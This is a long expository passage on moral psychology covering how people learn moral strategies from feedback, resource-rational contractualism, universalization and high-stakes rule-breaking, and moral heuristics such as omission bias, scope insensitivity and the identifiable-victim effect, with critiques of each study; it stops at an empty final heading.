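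Trust in rules was also harder to teach. Models of strategy learning best explained the choices of about 90% of people when cost-benefit reasoning worked, but only 28% to 42% when rules worked. Most of the rest seem to have learned something about acting or holding back. Maier and colleagues suggest that this happened because cost-benefit reasoning is a single method, while there are many moral rules. Someone who learns that it was right not to push the man has learned little about whether to buy stolen financial records to catch tax evaders. People may therefore have to learn to trust moral rules one at a time.

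### Whether people store strategies as values

Someone could learn to trust rules by storing a good feeling about following them (model-free learning), or by learning to predict that following them will turn out well. Maier and colleagues found evidence mainly for prediction. In new dilemmas, participants expected better results from whichever strategy had worked before. To test for model-free learning, the researchers asked participants how bad they felt when they imagined firing a fake gun at a fellow actor. The training didn't change those feelings (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations).

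Neither test is decisive. People who had only come to dislike an option might have inferred, when asked, that it would turn out badly. And 13 short stories were unlikely to change an aversion to guns built up over a lifetime.

Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues designed a better test in *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* (2025) by turning a dilemma into a two-step task. Each of 130 participants imagined working for a railway and made 125 decisions about a runaway wagon carrying dangerous pathogens. On the left track, it might burst into a reservoir and give about 100 people a disease that kills 2% of its victims. On the closed right track, it might kill a colleague. Obeying the closure sign and protecting the colleague meant sending the wagon left, but the right track had fewer expected deaths, one rather than two. In 30% of cases, the rare transitions, a computer fault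 sent the wagon down the track the participant hadn't chosen.

When the computer worked, people repeated their choice 90.2% of the time after a good outcome and 87.0% after a bad one. After a fault, the rates were almost identical, at 88.6% and 88.7%. A mixture of the two kinds of control would produce this pattern. When a fault leads to a good outcome, the stored value of the choice goes up, but a person who predicts outcomes sees that the other track was the safe one, so the two effects cancel out. The average weight on model-based control, the kind that predicts outcomes, was 0.45, so people seem to have relied slightly more on stored values.

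These effects are small, since people stuck with their choice nearly nine times in ten whatever happened. The dilemma was also the same every time, so participants may have been learning about the left and right tracks, or even two keys on the keyboard, instead of about rules and cost-benefit reasoning. Tahmasebi and colleagues plan to vary the dilemmas to test this.

### Learning whose welfare to count

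Whichever strategy a person uses, she also has to decide how much other people's welfare matters compared with her own. In *A computational theory of learning moral weights* (2026), Glen Spiteri, Maier and Lieder propose that people learn this from experience as well. In their theory, a person gives a weight to each kind of person she deals with. The weight she gives strangers, for example, goes up when she takes a stranger's interests into account and things go better than she expected, and goes down when they go worse.

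Suppose a shopkeeper lets a stranger take groceries and pay the next day. If he returns with the money and becomes a regular customer, she cares a little more about the next stranger, and if he disappears, she cares a little less. In *How Markets Teach Us to Care about Strangers*, Spiteri (2026) argues that markets provide many small successes like the first outcome.

Simulated people who learned in this way reproduced two patterns seen in real people. In 15 small-scale societies, people who depended more on market exchange gave more to strangers in dictator games. In Italy, a researcher dropped nearly 1,000 stamped letters in 188 towns, and passers-by were more likely to post them in towns where more people had or were looking for work, even if the name on the envelope wasn't Italian.

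The simulations show that this kind of learning could produce both patterns, but other processes could produce them too. For example, markets may develop more easily in towns where people already trust strangers. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (2017) presents an earlier model in which people learn how to trade off different people's welfare by interpreting what others do and say. Under that model, a child could learn to care about strangers by watching her parents, before she had traded with anyone.

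The newer model also implies that if the reward is what the shopkeeper herself gains, she will learn to care about people who can return her help, but not about people who have nothing to offer, such as a customer too poor to settle his bill. Many people would say that his welfare matters just as much, so weights learned this way could depart from their considered values in a predictable direction.

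### Habits that outlast their reasons

In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) created cooperative habits in the laboratory to test the social heuristics hypothesis, which holds that such habits carry over into new situations. Participants played a series of prisoner's dilemmas, games in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earned 4 units if both cooperated and 1 unit if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned the highest payoff and the cooperator earned nothing.

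In the cooperative setting, every round had a 7 in 8 chance of leading to another with the same partner. A player who defected against a cooperator gained 1 extra unit immediately, but lost 3 units in each of about seven further rounds if the partner then defected for the rest of the game. In the other setting, defecting gained a player 2 extra units and the chance of another round was only 1 in 8, so the expected loss from the partner's later defection was about 0.4 units. As intended, most people learned to cooperate in the first setting and to defect in the second.

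All 96 participants then played one-off games, in which partners had no later rounds to retaliate. In a dictator game, people from the cooperative setting gave away 22.7% of their money, compared with 9.5% for people from the other setting. Greater wealth doesn't explain the difference, because the researchers had adjusted the starting payments and the cooperators had slightly less money by then.

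Participants might still have been guessing what kind of person they were paired with, so Peysakhovich and Rand repeated the experiment online with 237 Americans. This time, participants gave to strangers who had not played in the earlier games. The corresponding figures were 27.4% and 16.5%. The replication is also reassuring because the first experiment had only six sessions, and everyone in a session was assigned to the same setting.

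In the first experiment, the earlier games mainly affected people who made at least one mistake on three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Among the 31 people who made no mistakes, the difference between the settings was not significant. This suggests that the games changed people's quick responses and that more reflective participants could override those responses. However, 31 people are too few to show that reflection removes the effect.

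In a second experiment, people from the cooperative setting were also more willing to pay to punish selfish players. A follow-up, *From good institutions to good norms*, found that people who had played a game in which a central authority punished participants then gave more in a dictator game than people who had played without punishment. However, they were no more willing to punish others directly. Generosity seems to carry over from one game to another more reliably than willingness to punish.

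These experiments don't show whether the carried-over habit is a mistake. A woman who gives a quarter of her money to a stranger may be glad she did, and a man who keeps nearly everything after an hour with defectors may be the one who would regret his choice, since the stranger never did anything to him.

Peysakhovich and Rand measured habits they had just created, whereas the aversion to pretend violence described earlier is presumably much older. In *Simulating Murder*, Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012) found that people whose blood vessels reacted more strongly to performing pretend violence were less willing to endorse harm in a moral dilemma. The reaction was stronger than during harmless actions that took as much energy, so physical effort doesn't explain it. *At the heart of harm* (2019) describes a replication that measured heart activity and assessed how aversive each act was.

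The reaction might still come from imagining a victim rather than from the act itself. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) tried to separate the two in their research on stage knives and broken legs, and their results suggested that the act was responsible. But nobody in these studies observed how the aversion developed. People may have learned it from harmful acts and still feel it when the act is harmless, or they may have been born with some of it. The experiments with prisoner's dilemmas are better evidence that learning is responsible, because the researchers decided at random who would learn what.

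### Well-trained intuitions

These habits look rather blind, but Peter Railton, who invented Juan and Linda, thinks moral intuitions can be much better. In *Moral Learning*, Railton (2017) argues that learning from experience can give people detailed models of the social world, which shape both their quick reactions and their deliberate plans. He borrows the basic idea from the philosopher David Hume, who held that people constantly extend past patterns to new cases and that experience corrects the expectations that fail.

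Railton's main analogy is with rats in a maze. When a rat reaches a junction, activity in its brain's map of the maze runs ahead along each possible path. While the rat rests, the map becomes active again, including along short cuts the rat has never taken. So an animal can prepare for situations it hasn't met, which it couldn't do with only a store of past rewards. Railton thinks people do something similar when they imagine how an action would feel to everyone it affects. An experienced nurse might sense that a son is pressing his mother, a patient, to refuse treatment, even if the nurse has never seen the family before and couldn't state a rule he has broken.

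On this view, people can also unlearn their community's prejudices. Someone who grew up hearing that immigrants are dishonest will expect her new immigrant neighbours to be dishonest, and that expectation will prove wrong if they keep returning what they borrow. Maier and colleagues' results offer some support, since their participants changed how they made moral decisions when they saw the outcomes.

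A rat finds out whether there is food at the end of the path, and a person can likewise find out that her remark hurt someone. But it is less clear how experience could teach her that hurting him was wrong, which limits the comparison with rats. Railton answers by appealing to empathy and to features that he thinks most moral theories share, such as impartiality and concern for everyone affected. He argues that ordinary learning can produce judgements with these features, without any special moral faculty.

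That seems possible, but accurate expectations don't guarantee it. A manager may learn that when she shouts at her staff, they stop complaining and finish on time. She becomes very good at predicting what they will do, but unless she also imagines what it is like to work for her, nothing in her experience will count as a mistake.

### The feedback that moral learning needs

Maier and colleagues are hopeful about moral learning where people get frequent, prompt and accurate feedback on their decisions. In their experiments, participants saw the outcome of each choice within seconds, in green text if it was good and red if it was bad, and the same strategy always worked. In preliminary results from a newer version of the task, people also seem to learn when the better strategy works only 70% of the time.

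Some parts of life come close to this. A parent who snaps at a small child sees the child's face at once, and will have many more chances to do better. Elsewhere the feedback is missing or misleading:

- A man who gives to a charity abroad rarely meets anyone it helped or failed to help.
- A teacher may never learn what her harshness did to a pupil, because the effects appear years after he has left.
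- Most people decide only once or twice in their lives whether a dying parent should have another operation, and they never find out what the other choice would have led to.
- A landlord hears from tenants who can afford to complain, so he may conclude that the others are content.

People have to notice available information to learn from it. UC Irvine's *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026), a summary of a talk by Lieder, describes moral learning as depending on selective attention, including attention to how one's past actions have affected distant people.

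When people can't see the consequences of their actions, they may learn from other people's reactions instead. *Moral decision making on the fly* describes two experiments in which participants learned new moral rules from corrections. Learning this way can spare people a lot of painful experience, since nobody needs to cause a fatal accident to learn not to drive drunk. But people who depend on correction will also pick up the mistakes of whoever corrects them.

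Maier and colleagues suggest that stories, which they regard as the closest everyday equivalent of their experiment, can fill the gap too. Breaking the rules does good in *Robin Hood* but ends in disaster in many other stories. But a story's writer decides what happens. In the experiment, two groups read the same dilemmas and drew opposite lessons because the researchers had written opposite endings. Two-thirds of participants thought what they encountered in the task was informative about the real world.

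## When people set a rule aside and think the case through

People sometimes decide to break their moral rules, however they learned them. A woman who would never enter her neighbour's house uninvited will climb through his window if she smells gas. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues try to explain when people make such exceptions and how they work out what to do instead. The proposal for AI systems by Levine and colleagues, mentioned earlier, builds on this theory of human psychology.

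### What the affected people would agree to

According to this theory, much of ordinary moral thinking aims, as contractualism does, to find what the people affected would agree to. People with different interests need arrangements that leave each of them better off, and ideally they would negotiate a separate one for each case.

Economists often predict the result of a negotiation with the Nash bargaining solution, the division with the largest product of the two people's gains. Suppose two people have to divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Someone who cares only about the total would give all ten to the second person, for a total of $20. The first person would never accept that, and the product of the gains would be zero. With five tokens each, they gain $5 and $10. The total is only $15, but the product is 50, the highest of any division. Levine and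 colleagues think the even split is probably closer to most people's idea of fairness.

On this theory a moral rule is usually a shortcut to agreement, whereas for Mill and Hare it was a shortcut to the greatest happiness. The difference matters for promises, which a contractualist has to keep unless the other party would release her. The man on Smart's desert island would have to ask whether his dying friend would have agreed to let the money go to a hospital instead of the jockey club.

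### Ways to save effort

People can save effort by imagining or remembering a negotiation instead of holding one, and by settling something they can use again. The theory combines these in a grid. Here it is for Ruth and Nadia, who share a flat:

| What they settle | By talking | By imagining the talk | By reusing an earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| This case only | Ruth asks if she can have Nadia's last egg | Ruth guesses that Nadia would say yes | Nadia didn't mind last time |
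| How much each person's welfare counts | They discuss how far to put themselves out for each other | Ruth wonders if Nadia would feel taken for granted | Ruth weighs up costs and benefits the way they usually do |
| Which kinds of action are acceptable | They agree on a washing-up rota | Ruth pictures the kitchen if everyone left their pans | Ruth follows the rota |

Talking takes the most effort but is the most accurate method, since Nadia knows best what she wants. Larger groups can talk things through too. Fishermen who share a fishery often negotiate informal rules for using it, though they could hardly renegotiate every time someone casts a net.

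One person can do "virtual bargaining" alone, by imagining the negotiation. A doctor who finds someone unconscious after a car crash can operate because she presumes that he would consent if he could. Virtual bargaining takes less time than asking, but it requires an accurate idea of what the other person wants.

Asking "what if everyone did that?" also involves imagining an agreement, but about a rule for a whole community. Levine and colleagues don't say whether this takes more or less effort than imagined bargaining over a single act. It probably depends on who is involved. Ruth can easily guess what Nadia thinks about an egg, but someone about to drop a wrapper in a park knows nothing about the other visitors, so she may find it easier to picture the park full of wrappers than to imagine bargaining with them.

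If people have already settled how much each person's welfare counts, they can skip the negotiation, but they still have to predict consequences. Parents who give their three children equal weight have to work out how to cut a cake when one child wants the icing, one wants a corner and one wants the sugar rose. These weights also vary with the situation. A nursery teacher puts his pupils first at work, but not when he visits his elderly parents.

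A stored rule requires the least effort, but it must be neither too narrow nor too broad. Levine and colleagues give the example of a rule against stealing from a woman in a floral dress at a particular café on 7 May. It never gives a wrong answer, but it is useful only once. The rule "Don't do anything!" applies everywhere, but it is wrong whenever someone ought to act. Useful rules fall between these extremes, so they will sometimes give the wrong answer.

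Radkani and Saxe, in *Delegation to legitimate authority as a resource rational mechanism*, add that people can also save effort by letting a legitimate representative decide. A trade union member, for example, can let the union's officials bargain over her pay.

### When to escalate

Levine and colleagues expect people to move from a stored answer to a more demanding method in three circumstances:

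- The situation is unusual, so earlier agreements are a poor guide to it.
- The stakes are high, so a mistake would be expensive.
- The person suspects that she would do better out of a fresh negotiation than under the existing rule.

Hare also recommended critical thinking for unusual cases. But he would have been alarmed by the last item on the list, which is a prediction about what people do, not advice. If two colleagues want the same empty office and the rule gives it to whoever has served longer, the newer one has a motive to ask whether the rule is fair.

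People who set a rule aside and think the case through may do it badly. Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, point out that real negotiators overestimate the strength of their arguments, the fairness of their position and how far other people will agree with them. Some of this misunderstanding persists after they negotiate. In an imagined negotiation, nobody else is there to object. A man who wonders whether his neighbour would mind him blocking her drive for ten minutes has to supply her answer himself, and he wants to park. Imagined negotiation may therefore be least reliable in some of the cases where people most want to use it.

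People can often find an exception to a rule by working out what the rule is for, without going back to a full negotiation. In a coffee shop, most people would let a customer who got the wrong drink go straight to the counter, but not a customer who is merely in a hurry. Skipping the queue would help both customers equally, so the benefit to them can't explain the difference. Levine and colleagues suggest that people see the queue as a way of sharing out the waiting and the coffee fairly. Unlike the customer in a hurry, the one with the wrong drink has already waited her turn.

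### Painting the neighbour's house

In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) tested imagined bargaining with a story that participants were unlikely to have a ready answer for. A rich stranger offers a man called Hank money to do one of ten things to his neighbour's property, ranging from painting the mailbox blue to demolishing the house. Each of the 360 participants judged all ten requests, either at a single price between $100 and $1 million or in a version where Hank had to comply to save his son's life.

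Someone who applies the rule that only owners may alter their property would reject every offer, while someone who imagines bargaining would ask whether the money would cover what the neighbour would want for the damage. To estimate that amount, the researchers asked another 100 people how much they would demand to let a stranger do each kind of damage to their own property. As the bargaining account predicts, participants approved more often when the offer was higher and less often when the other group had demanded more for that kind of damage.

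These averages don't show that about 60% of participants rejected every case they saw. They may have had a firm rule about property, or imagined the negotiation and concluded that the neighbour would refuse, though it is hard to believe that a neighbour would turn down $1 million for a mailbox.

Adding up the benefits could also explain why higher offers were more acceptable, since $1 million is worth more than a repainted mailbox. So the researchers also asked how much Hank should give his neighbour. On the simplest utilitarian account, he could keep everything, because the total benefit is the same however the money is split. On the bargaining account, he should at least pay for the damage and may owe half, because the deal needs the neighbour's permission. According to Levine, Chater and colleagues, imagined bargaining explains people's judgements in this research better than rules or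 total welfare do.

Agreement seems to matter in less unusual situations too. In *Contractualist Concerns Shape Moral Decisions and Moral Judgments*, Le Pargneux, Chater and Zeitoun report five experiments with 3,636 people in which agreement and consent affected what people chose and what they thought was right.

### What if everyone did that?

Other experiments have examined how people judge an action by imagining that everyone was allowed to do it. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked participants about people who fish in the same lake, where a new kind of hook catches more fish. The hook does no harm if a few people use it, but if many did, the fish would die out. Participants thought it was less acceptable for one man to use the hook when many others also wanted to, even though his own catch would do no harm. Children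 gave similar answers.

A rule such as "don't overfish" can't easily explain this, because the man does the same thing in each version. The consequences of his act can't easily explain it either, because they are harmless. Participants seem to have imagined what would happen if everyone who wanted the hook felt free to use it.

The same reasoning can justify breaking a rule. In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) studied how people judge someone who skips a queue. They argued that people use both this kind of reasoning and the likely outcome of the particular act. A customer who goes to the front for a napkin delays the others by a second or two. The queue would hardly slow down if everyone who only needed a napkin went to the front, but if everyone in a hurry did, there would soon be no queue.

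Picturing a whole community would take a lot of effort if people tried to include everything. In the fishing case, someone can leave out the weather, the price of fish and the other fishermen's families, but she has to consider how many people want to use the hook and how many users the lake can withstand. If she ignores how many want to use it and imagines everyone doing so, she will condemn the man even when nobody else is interested. By the same reasoning, she could condemn anyone who becomes a dentist, since people would starve if everyone did. The method therefore saves effort only for people who already know which facts matter.

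Levine, Chater and colleagues also expect people to use this question when deciding which rules to adopt, not just when judging a single act, but they say nobody has tested this yet.

### Do people think harder when more is at stake?

*Resource-rational moral judgment* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) tested the prediction about high stakes with 200 people. Each person read one version of one story, with 50 people in each group.

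In the first story, a doctor at an urgent care clinic has ten patients in a queue. The usual rule is first come, first served, but the patient at the front never has the most severe symptoms. Symptoms range from mild to moderate in the low-stakes version and from moderate to severe in the high-stakes version. The gap in severity between the first patient and the sickest one is the same in both.

The second story brings back Hank and the stranger, who now wants him to paint ten neighbours' front doors blue. The stranger offers $50,000 in one version and $5 million in the other. Participants rated how acceptable it would be to follow the rule and to break it, on a scale from 1 to 7:

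| Story | Option | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical queue | Treat the first person in line | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Medical queue | Treat someone else first | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Painted doors | Turn the stranger away | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Painted doors | Paint the doors | 4.4 | 5.3 |

In the queue, higher stakes reversed people's preference. With the doors, people still preferred to follow the rule when the offer was $5 million, but by a smaller margin. The fall from 6.4 to 5.9 is weak evidence, because it was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which checks only for a change in the predicted direction. Wu and colleagues put the same questions to three language models of the time. GPT-4's ratings came closest to people's, while those of GPT-3.5 and Mixtral mostly didn't change with the stakes.

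Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) went further in *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, building a probabilistic model of how each person decides. About a third of their participants followed the rule when little was at stake and switched to imagined bargaining when a lot was. Another third always followed the rule, and the remaining third always bargained. A model in which people think harder about less important cases didn't fit the data. If these proportions are typical, the theory's prediction that people switch to bargaining when the stakes are high is right for about a third of people, while the rest use one method whatever the stakes.

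### The same method with a different answer

The experiments recorded people's answers, and a person can reach a different answer by the same method, so these results don't show that high stakes make people put in more effort.

Suppose someone deciding which patient to treat first always weighs the harm of waiting against the unfairness of skipping the queue. She scores each patient's symptoms from 1 to 10 and takes the harm of waiting to be the square of the score. At low stakes, the first patient in the queue scores 2 and the sickest scores 5, so treating the sickest first prevents 25 − 4 = 21 units of harm. At high stakes, they score 6 and 9, so it prevents 81 − 36 = 45 units. If she counts the unfairness as 30 units, she will keep to the queue in the first case and treat the sickest patient first in the second, even though she uses the same method and the gap in severity is three points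 both times.

Someone else might not calculate in either case. Many people have probably learned the rule "first come, first served, except in emergencies" and could apply it to severe symptoms as quickly as to mild ones.

The painted doors raise a similar problem. When approval rose with the price, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues took this as a sign that people were imagining a bargain all along, while Wu and colleagues took it as a sign that more people had started imagining one. Wu and colleagues argue that even the lower offer, $5,000 a door, is well above the average amount people demand for having a door painted, so anyone imagining a bargain should accept both offers. But some neighbours will want much more than the average, perhaps because a grandfather made the door. At $500,000 a door, Hank can be more confident that all ten would agree.

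Participants' suggestions for sharing the money are better evidence. Many thought Hank should give his neighbours about half when the offer was $5 million. Answers varied more when it was $50,000, and more people suggested small payments that would roughly cover the damage. The rule about property can't produce a figure of one half. Imagined bargaining can, but so can the norm of splitting a windfall equally, which Levine, Chater and colleagues describe as common to many cultures, so some participants may have swapped one stored rule for another.

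Trujillo and colleagues' results help, because their comparison included people who bargain whatever the stakes, and that description fitted only a third of participants. But the researchers also had to infer how participants decided from the answers they gave, which is impossible when two methods give the same answer. In the footbridge dilemma, a person who thinks hard about what the heavy man would consent to will probably refuse to push him, and so will a person who just follows the rule against killing.

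Researchers could measure effort more directly. Wu and colleagues suggest limiting people's time or prompting them to think for longer. If high stakes change people's answers by making them deliberate, a deadline should make them follow the rule more often. Wu and colleagues also cite a 2017 experiment by Kool, Gershman and Cushman, which found that people relied more on demanding strategies in a learning task when the researchers multiplied the rewards. Such tasks, including the two-step task, provide clearer evidence that people put in more effort when the rewards are larger. Moral versions of these tasks could vary how many shocks a stranger will get.

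### The debate of 2026

In June 2026, the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on resource-rational contractualism. Several accept that people use moral shortcuts to save effort but question whether the purpose of those shortcuts is agreement.

In *What is Morality for?*, Lieder, Cheung and Maier argue that other moral theories fit the same scheme. Rules could just as well be low-effort approximations to global consequentialism, which judges acts, rules, habits and motives by their results. Rules could also serve several moral aims at once. Two of these researchers had already found that people learn which strategy to trust from how their decisions turn out. Learning this way doesn't require anyone to imagine an agreement.

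In the medical queue, the more demanding alternative to the rule was to work out which patient would benefit most. A utilitarian would also expect people to do this when the stakes rise. To show that people go by agreement rather than total welfare, researchers need cases where the two conflict, like the ten tokens or the division of the stranger's money.

Other commentators doubt that rational agreements are always moral. Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, asked people about two scenarios with outcomes that fit Nash's account of rational bargaining. Over 80% said that one outcome was immoral, and "immoral" was also the most common answer about the other. Levine, Chater and colleagues had conceded part of this point in the original article. A worker with no other options may agree to terrible pay and conditions, and the Nash solution predicts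 a worse deal for her because she is desperate. Many people still think that her employer wrongs her.

Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, objects that the theory can't easily explain moral judgements about animals and future generations. Hens can't bargain with a farmer over the size of their cages, and people in the twenty-third century have nothing to offer us in return for a stable climate. He also thinks Levine and colleagues overstate how much rival theories fail to explain.

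In their original article, Levine and colleagues suggest some ways to deal with cases like these. People may apply an agreement more widely than its logic requires, as a shopkeeper does when he treats a passing tourist as politely as a regular customer. They may be generous to those who can't bargain in order to impress those who can. Or they may imagine an agreement between people who don't know what position they will occupy in society. On the first suggestion, if concern for hens is courtesy that has spread too far, the theory has to count it as a kind of mistake. But many people who care about hens would still endorse that concern after long reflection, so it isn't a mistake by their own values.

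Kardos, in *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism*, questions the ordering of the methods. He argues that the amount of computation available to a person doesn't determine which method she uses, because people prefer some kinds of judgement to others, and stored responses keep influencing them. Trujillo and colleagues' participants fit this description fairly well. Two-thirds of them kept to one method even when the stakes changed, and there is no obvious reason to think the rule-followers had less time or ability than the others.

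In *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues reply to commentaries on their theory. They say the commentaries both advance the theory and clarify its limitations, and they revise it in response. They had never claimed that the theory covered everything. The original article excludes parents' sense of duty to their children, for example, because an infant has no bargaining power and evolution explains that sense of duty more simply.

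The evidence therefore supports the theory's claim about saving effort better than its claim about agreement. People use methods that take little effort for some moral questions and more demanding ones for others, but the same evidence fits several accounts of what they are trying to achieve.

### Trusting people who don't calculate

People have reasons besides saving effort to settle a moral question without deliberating. Kuhlmeier and Dunfield point out in *The third axis* that to make agreements that work, people first have to find partners who will keep them. One way to judge a possible partner is to watch how she makes decisions.

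In *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested whether people help without calculating in order to appear trustworthy. In one experiment, participants could pay to help someone and chose whether to check the exact price first. In another, the researchers measured how long participants took to decide. In both, people were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they had decided. Observers trusted these helpers more than people who helped after checking the price, and the helpers who hadn't calculated were in fact more trustworthy.

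If people skipped the calculation only to save effort, they should have skipped it equally often whether or not anyone was watching. Not checking the price meant they might help when it was too expensive, a risk they seem to have accepted in return for a better reputation. Someone who helps without looking at the price will probably help when the price is high, which is when a partner needs her most.

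In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues studied sacred values, which people refuse to trade for money or other ordinary goods. In one story, a hospital administrator can spend a large sum on a transplant that will save a boy's life, or keep the money for the hospital's other needs. Participants thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time, even when he ended up saving the boy. When he had to choose between the lives of two boys, they thought better of him for deliberating.

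This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people should think harder when more is at stake. A boy's life is at stake in both versions, but participants wanted careful thought only when the choice was between two lives. They seem to have thought less of the administrator for considering the money at all, perhaps because it suggested that he might have let the boy die for a high enough sum.

Concern for reputation can also lead people to act against their own values. The hospital's other needs might include equipment that would save several patients over the next few years. An administrator who cares about all his patients would want to know that before spending the money, and it might change his decision. But people know who the boy is, while nobody can yet identify the other patients. If the administrator stops to estimate their number, he risks appearing to put a price on a child's life.

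## Where moral shortcuts go wrong

Refusing to put a price on a child's life is usually a good rule, but a hospital administrator who follows it fails other patients. In *On moral intuitions and moral heuristics* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that moral heuristics are everywhere and regularly lead people into error. People learn a generalisation from cases where it works well, then treat it as a universal principle, even where the reason for it is absent.

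Sunstein thinks some critics of pollution permits apply a good rule about crime to a case it doesn't fit. Nobody may buy permission to assault someone, because the right amount of assault is none, and these critics object in the same way to letting factories pay to pollute. But some pollution is a by-product of making things people need, such as electricity.

He says much the same about a carmaker that leaves out a safety device after calculating that the device would cost $100 million and save four lives. People tend to punish such a company more severely than one that took a risk without doing the calculation. "Don't do what you know will kill someone" is an excellent rule for a man cutting down a tree in his garden, but few people think it should stop a government from building motorways, even though the government knows that people will die on them.

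### Answering an easier question

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick explain many such errors by attribute substitution, in which someone faced with a hard question answers an easier one instead. Sunstein (2013), in *Is Deontology a Heuristic?*, describes a factual case. Asked how many words in four pages of a novel end in "ing", most people give a higher number than when asked how many have "n" as the second-to-last letter. That is impossible, since every word of the first kind is also of the second. It happens in three steps:

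1. The person needs to know something she can't easily find out, here the number of words.
2. Something related comes to mind without effort, here how easily she can think of examples.
3. She uses the second as her answer to the first, usually without noticing the switch.

She may then check the answer and correct it, but often she doesn't.

A juror who has to decide how much a company should pay may instead ask herself how angry she is. Law students unsure what the American constitution requires sometimes ask what Justice Antonin Scalia would have said, and agree or disagree with him according to their politics. Such substitutions work as long as the easy question and the hard one have similar answers. The juror's anger is a poor guide to what a fine will achieve, even if it is a fair guide to how badly the company behaved.

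Because moral answers are hard to check, experimenters look for factors that should change people's answers but don't, or that change them but shouldn't.

### Harm by doing nothing

In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov (1994) summarise a well-known experiment they published in 1990. Participants imagined a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but itself kill some children. The researchers asked participants for the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate their own child.

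If an unvaccinated child has a 10 in 10,000 risk of dying, a parent who cared only about her child's survival would accept a vaccine with any lower risk of death. Most participants set their limit well below 9 in 10,000. Among these reluctant participants, the average limit was about 5, and some would accept no risk from the vaccine at all. A parent whose limit is 5 would turn down a vaccine that kills 6 in 10,000 and leave her child with a risk of 10 in 10,000.

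Psychologists use the term "omission bias" for this preference for harm through inaction. The bias shrank sharply when the researchers told participants that the children killed by the vaccine were the same ones the flu would have killed. Baron and Ritov suggest that people otherwise count deaths from the vaccine and the disease separately, and give more weight to the deaths they would add than to those they would prevent.

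Omission bias may affect real decisions. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues sent 200 surveys to subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Baron and Ritov report that the bias was correlated with mothers' resistance to the vaccine. Causation could run either way, though, since a mother who already distrusts vaccines will probably also name a low figure for acceptable risk in an imaginary case.

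Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, dispute that these studies show a general preference for inaction. Critics have objected that parents normally just decide whether to vaccinate, and may be confused when asked to name the highest death rate they would accept. Some parents may also refuse to trade one risk of death against another, whichever option involves acting.

Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) avoided these problems in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* by repeating a 1991 experiment that used simpler stories. In one story, a tennis player called John knows that his opponent is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, the opponent orders it himself and John says nothing. In the original experiment, 10 of the 33 people who compared the endings thought recommending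 the dressing was worse, and nobody thought staying silent was worse.

Jamison and colleagues showed each of 313 people only one ending, so nobody could compare the harmful action with the omission. People still judged the action more immoral, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations, so a random person who read about an action would judge it more harshly than a random person who read about an omission about 63% of the time. But participants also thought that people who acted had intended the harm more and done more to cause it. Most people consider intention and causation morally relevant, so part of the difference may be a reasonable response to what participants believed had happened.

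### Numbers that make no difference

In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and other economists asked people how much their households would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. They told one group that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so the last group offered only 10% more than the first to save 100 times as many birds.

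When people are asked how much they would pay to save birds from oil, the number of birds can make little difference to their answers. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. Attribute substitution may explain it. People imagine a bird soaked in oil and offer an amount that matches how the image makes them feel, and the image is much the same however many birds there are.

People can also give too much weight to the share of lives saved rather than the number. In a 1997 study, David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues described aid that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp. Participants thought the aid was more worthwhile if the camp held 11,000 people than if it held 250,000, apparently because the aid would save a larger share of the smaller camp.

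In many later environmental surveys, people do offer more to protect more, but their offers usually rise much less than the quantity protected. Offering the same amount for any number of birds isn't necessarily a mistake. A family with $80 to spare for wildlife can't offer a hundred times as much for a hundred times as many birds, and some people may only be expressing support for conservation. The mistake is clearer when someone chooses between two charities. If she wants to save birds but gives her $80 to the charity that will save fewer, and it has no other advantage, she has failed by her own standards.

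### One child with a name

Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic reported in 2007 that people give more to a single identified victim than to victims described by statistics. Participants had earned $5 for filling in a survey and could donate any of it to a charity fighting hunger in Africa. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. A third group read both and gave $1.43, so adding the statistics to Rokia's story seems to have made people less generous.

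Charities took this finding seriously, but the evidence for it has weakened. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled experiments on the effect in 2016 and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) reanalysed those experiments and found signs that journals had favoured positive results. They then repeated parts of the Rokia study with a much larger sample and found no effect. Their participants decided about imaginary money, which may have affected the result, but the original study is no longer good evidence of a strong general tendency.

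Maier, Wong and Feldman suggest that people neglect how many victims there are, rather than particularly favouring an identified victim. If so, someone who would give $2 for Rokia would also give about $2 for a million children. Being able to picture a victim may still matter in other ways, as the experiments on honesty suggest.

### Punishment as anger

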